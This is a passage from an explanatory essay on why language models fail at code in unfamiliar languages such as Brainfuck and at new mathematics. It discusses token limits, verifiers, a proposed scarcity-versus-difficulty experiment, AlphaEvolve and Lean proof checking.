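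Some solutions are too long for a model to write out. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, moving n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 32,767 for 15 disks, or about 164,000 tokens at five tokens per move. Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) uses this puzzle to argue that reasoning models collapse on complex problems. Interconnects' *The rise of reasoning machines* objects that the models couldn't output enough tokens to solve the larger versions, and suggests that models may learn to solve such problems by running code. A program of a few lines can print all the moves, so failing to write them out isn't evidence that a model doesn't know the method.

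### Why better checks aren't enough

A model checking its own code lacks the same knowledge it lacked when writing it. This explains why errors survive the check, but not why the model makes so many. In EsoLang-Bench, adding a critic didn't help, as this explanation predicts, but accurate feedback from the interpreter didn't help much either. An accurate verifier rejects most wrong programs, but the model still has to write a correct one.

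The explanation based on tools has more support, because the ban on generators changed the method while the model stayed the same. But tools alone aren't enough, since Kimi K2.5 had them and still failed almost every Brainfuck problem, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did well on those problems only with a library of working code. The strategy also requires a complete description of the target language and a way to run programs in it, and a company's undocumented internal language might have neither.

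### An experiment to separate scarcity from difficulty

Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that only a controlled experiment could show that scarcity is the cause. They suggest creating a small artificial language with syntax as complex as a real language's, and testing models trained on different amounts of it. To measure the effect of difficulty as well, the experiment would need at least two such languages. One could be as convenient as Python but use invented words and symbols, and the other could work like Brainfuck, with a row of cells and only a few commands.

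Researchers would make copies of one open model and train each copy on a different amount of code in one of the languages, from none to perhaps 100 million tokens. They would adjust the amount of other text to keep the total the same. The training programs couldn't include solutions to the test problems, and every copy would get full documentation during the test. The two simplest explanations predict different results:

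| If success depends only on | Convenient, little training | Convenient, much training | Awkward, little training | Awkward, much training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | Low | High | Low | High |
| Difficulty | High | High | Low | Low |

Models will most likely improve at both languages with training but need more of it for the awkward one. If so, researchers could estimate how much extra data offsets a given amount of awkwardness. Repeating the test with short and long programs would measure the effect of state tracking, and repeating it with tools would show whether agents can avoid the problem altogether.

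An easier test would swap the meanings of Brainfuck's eight commands, so that `+` might move the pointer and `>` might raise the number in a cell. Every program would be as long and as hard to plan as before, but the model's experience of real Brainfuck would no longer apply. Scores without tools are too close to zero for this test to show much, so agents that have to write the code directly would be better subjects. They solve about a third of the problems, which leaves room for their scores to fall. If their scores barely fell, familiarity with Brainfuck code was contributing little. A larger fall would be harder to interpret, because old habits could interfere with the new meanings, as they can in ThonPy.

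### New mathematics with an exact checker

An unsolved problem is, in one sense, as far as possible from existing solutions, because there is no solution to remember. Sharma and Chopra's appendix includes one example, the method for multiplying 4×4 matrices that Google DeepMind's system AlphaEvolve found in 2025. A program can check such a method exactly by multiplying out the symbols and comparing the result with the definition of matrix multiplication.

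This result shows that the lack of an existing solution doesn't by itself prevent a model from solving a problem. AlphaEvolve needed a new method, but it could express that method in algebra and ordinary program code, which both have a large public literature. A Brainfuck exercise can be solved with a known method, but the model has to express it in an unfamiliar language. "Distance from existing solutions" therefore includes at least the novelty of the method and the unfamiliarity of the language, and a model can handle one well and the other poorly.

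In a broader sample of 700 problems from the public database, an agent built on Google's Gemini found seemingly new solutions to five (0.7%) and located published solutions to eight more, according to Sharma and Chopra. A problem that a database lists as open may therefore be closer to existing solutions than it looks. The results date from January 2026, so the low rate is weak evidence about newer models.

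An exact checker is especially useful for long arguments, where a single mistake can invalidate everything that follows. In Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, a computer checks every step and rejects faulty ones, so a model can correct a mistake before building on it.

But a proof checker can't find the proof for the model. *Ineq-Comp* tested models that write Lean proofs on simple variations of elementary inequalities. For instance, duplicating the variables in a² + b² ≥ 2ab gives a² + b² + c² + d² ≥ 2ab + 2cd, which can be proved by applying the original inequality twice. Most of the models struggled with variations that people find easy, although Lean would have confirmed any correct proof. At least one model, Kimina-7B, had only 7 billion parameters, so larger models may do better. As with Kimi in Brainfuck, a reliable verifier helped only when the model had a reasonable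 chance of producing a correct answer.

Written mathematics is less reliable when there is no exact way to check it. In 1879, Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions have different colours. Mathematicians accepted it for 11 years, until Percy Heawood found a mistake. A model's written proof can contain an error that is just as hard to see.

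Even an exact checker confirms only that a proof establishes the given formal statement. If that statement has the wrong sign, Lean will accept a correct proof of the wrong result. For a famous conjecture, experts can compare a short formal statement with one that mathematicians have used for over a century. Software requirements are often longer and less settled. In the earlier shop discount example, a formal proof based on the same misreading would have passed, as the test did.
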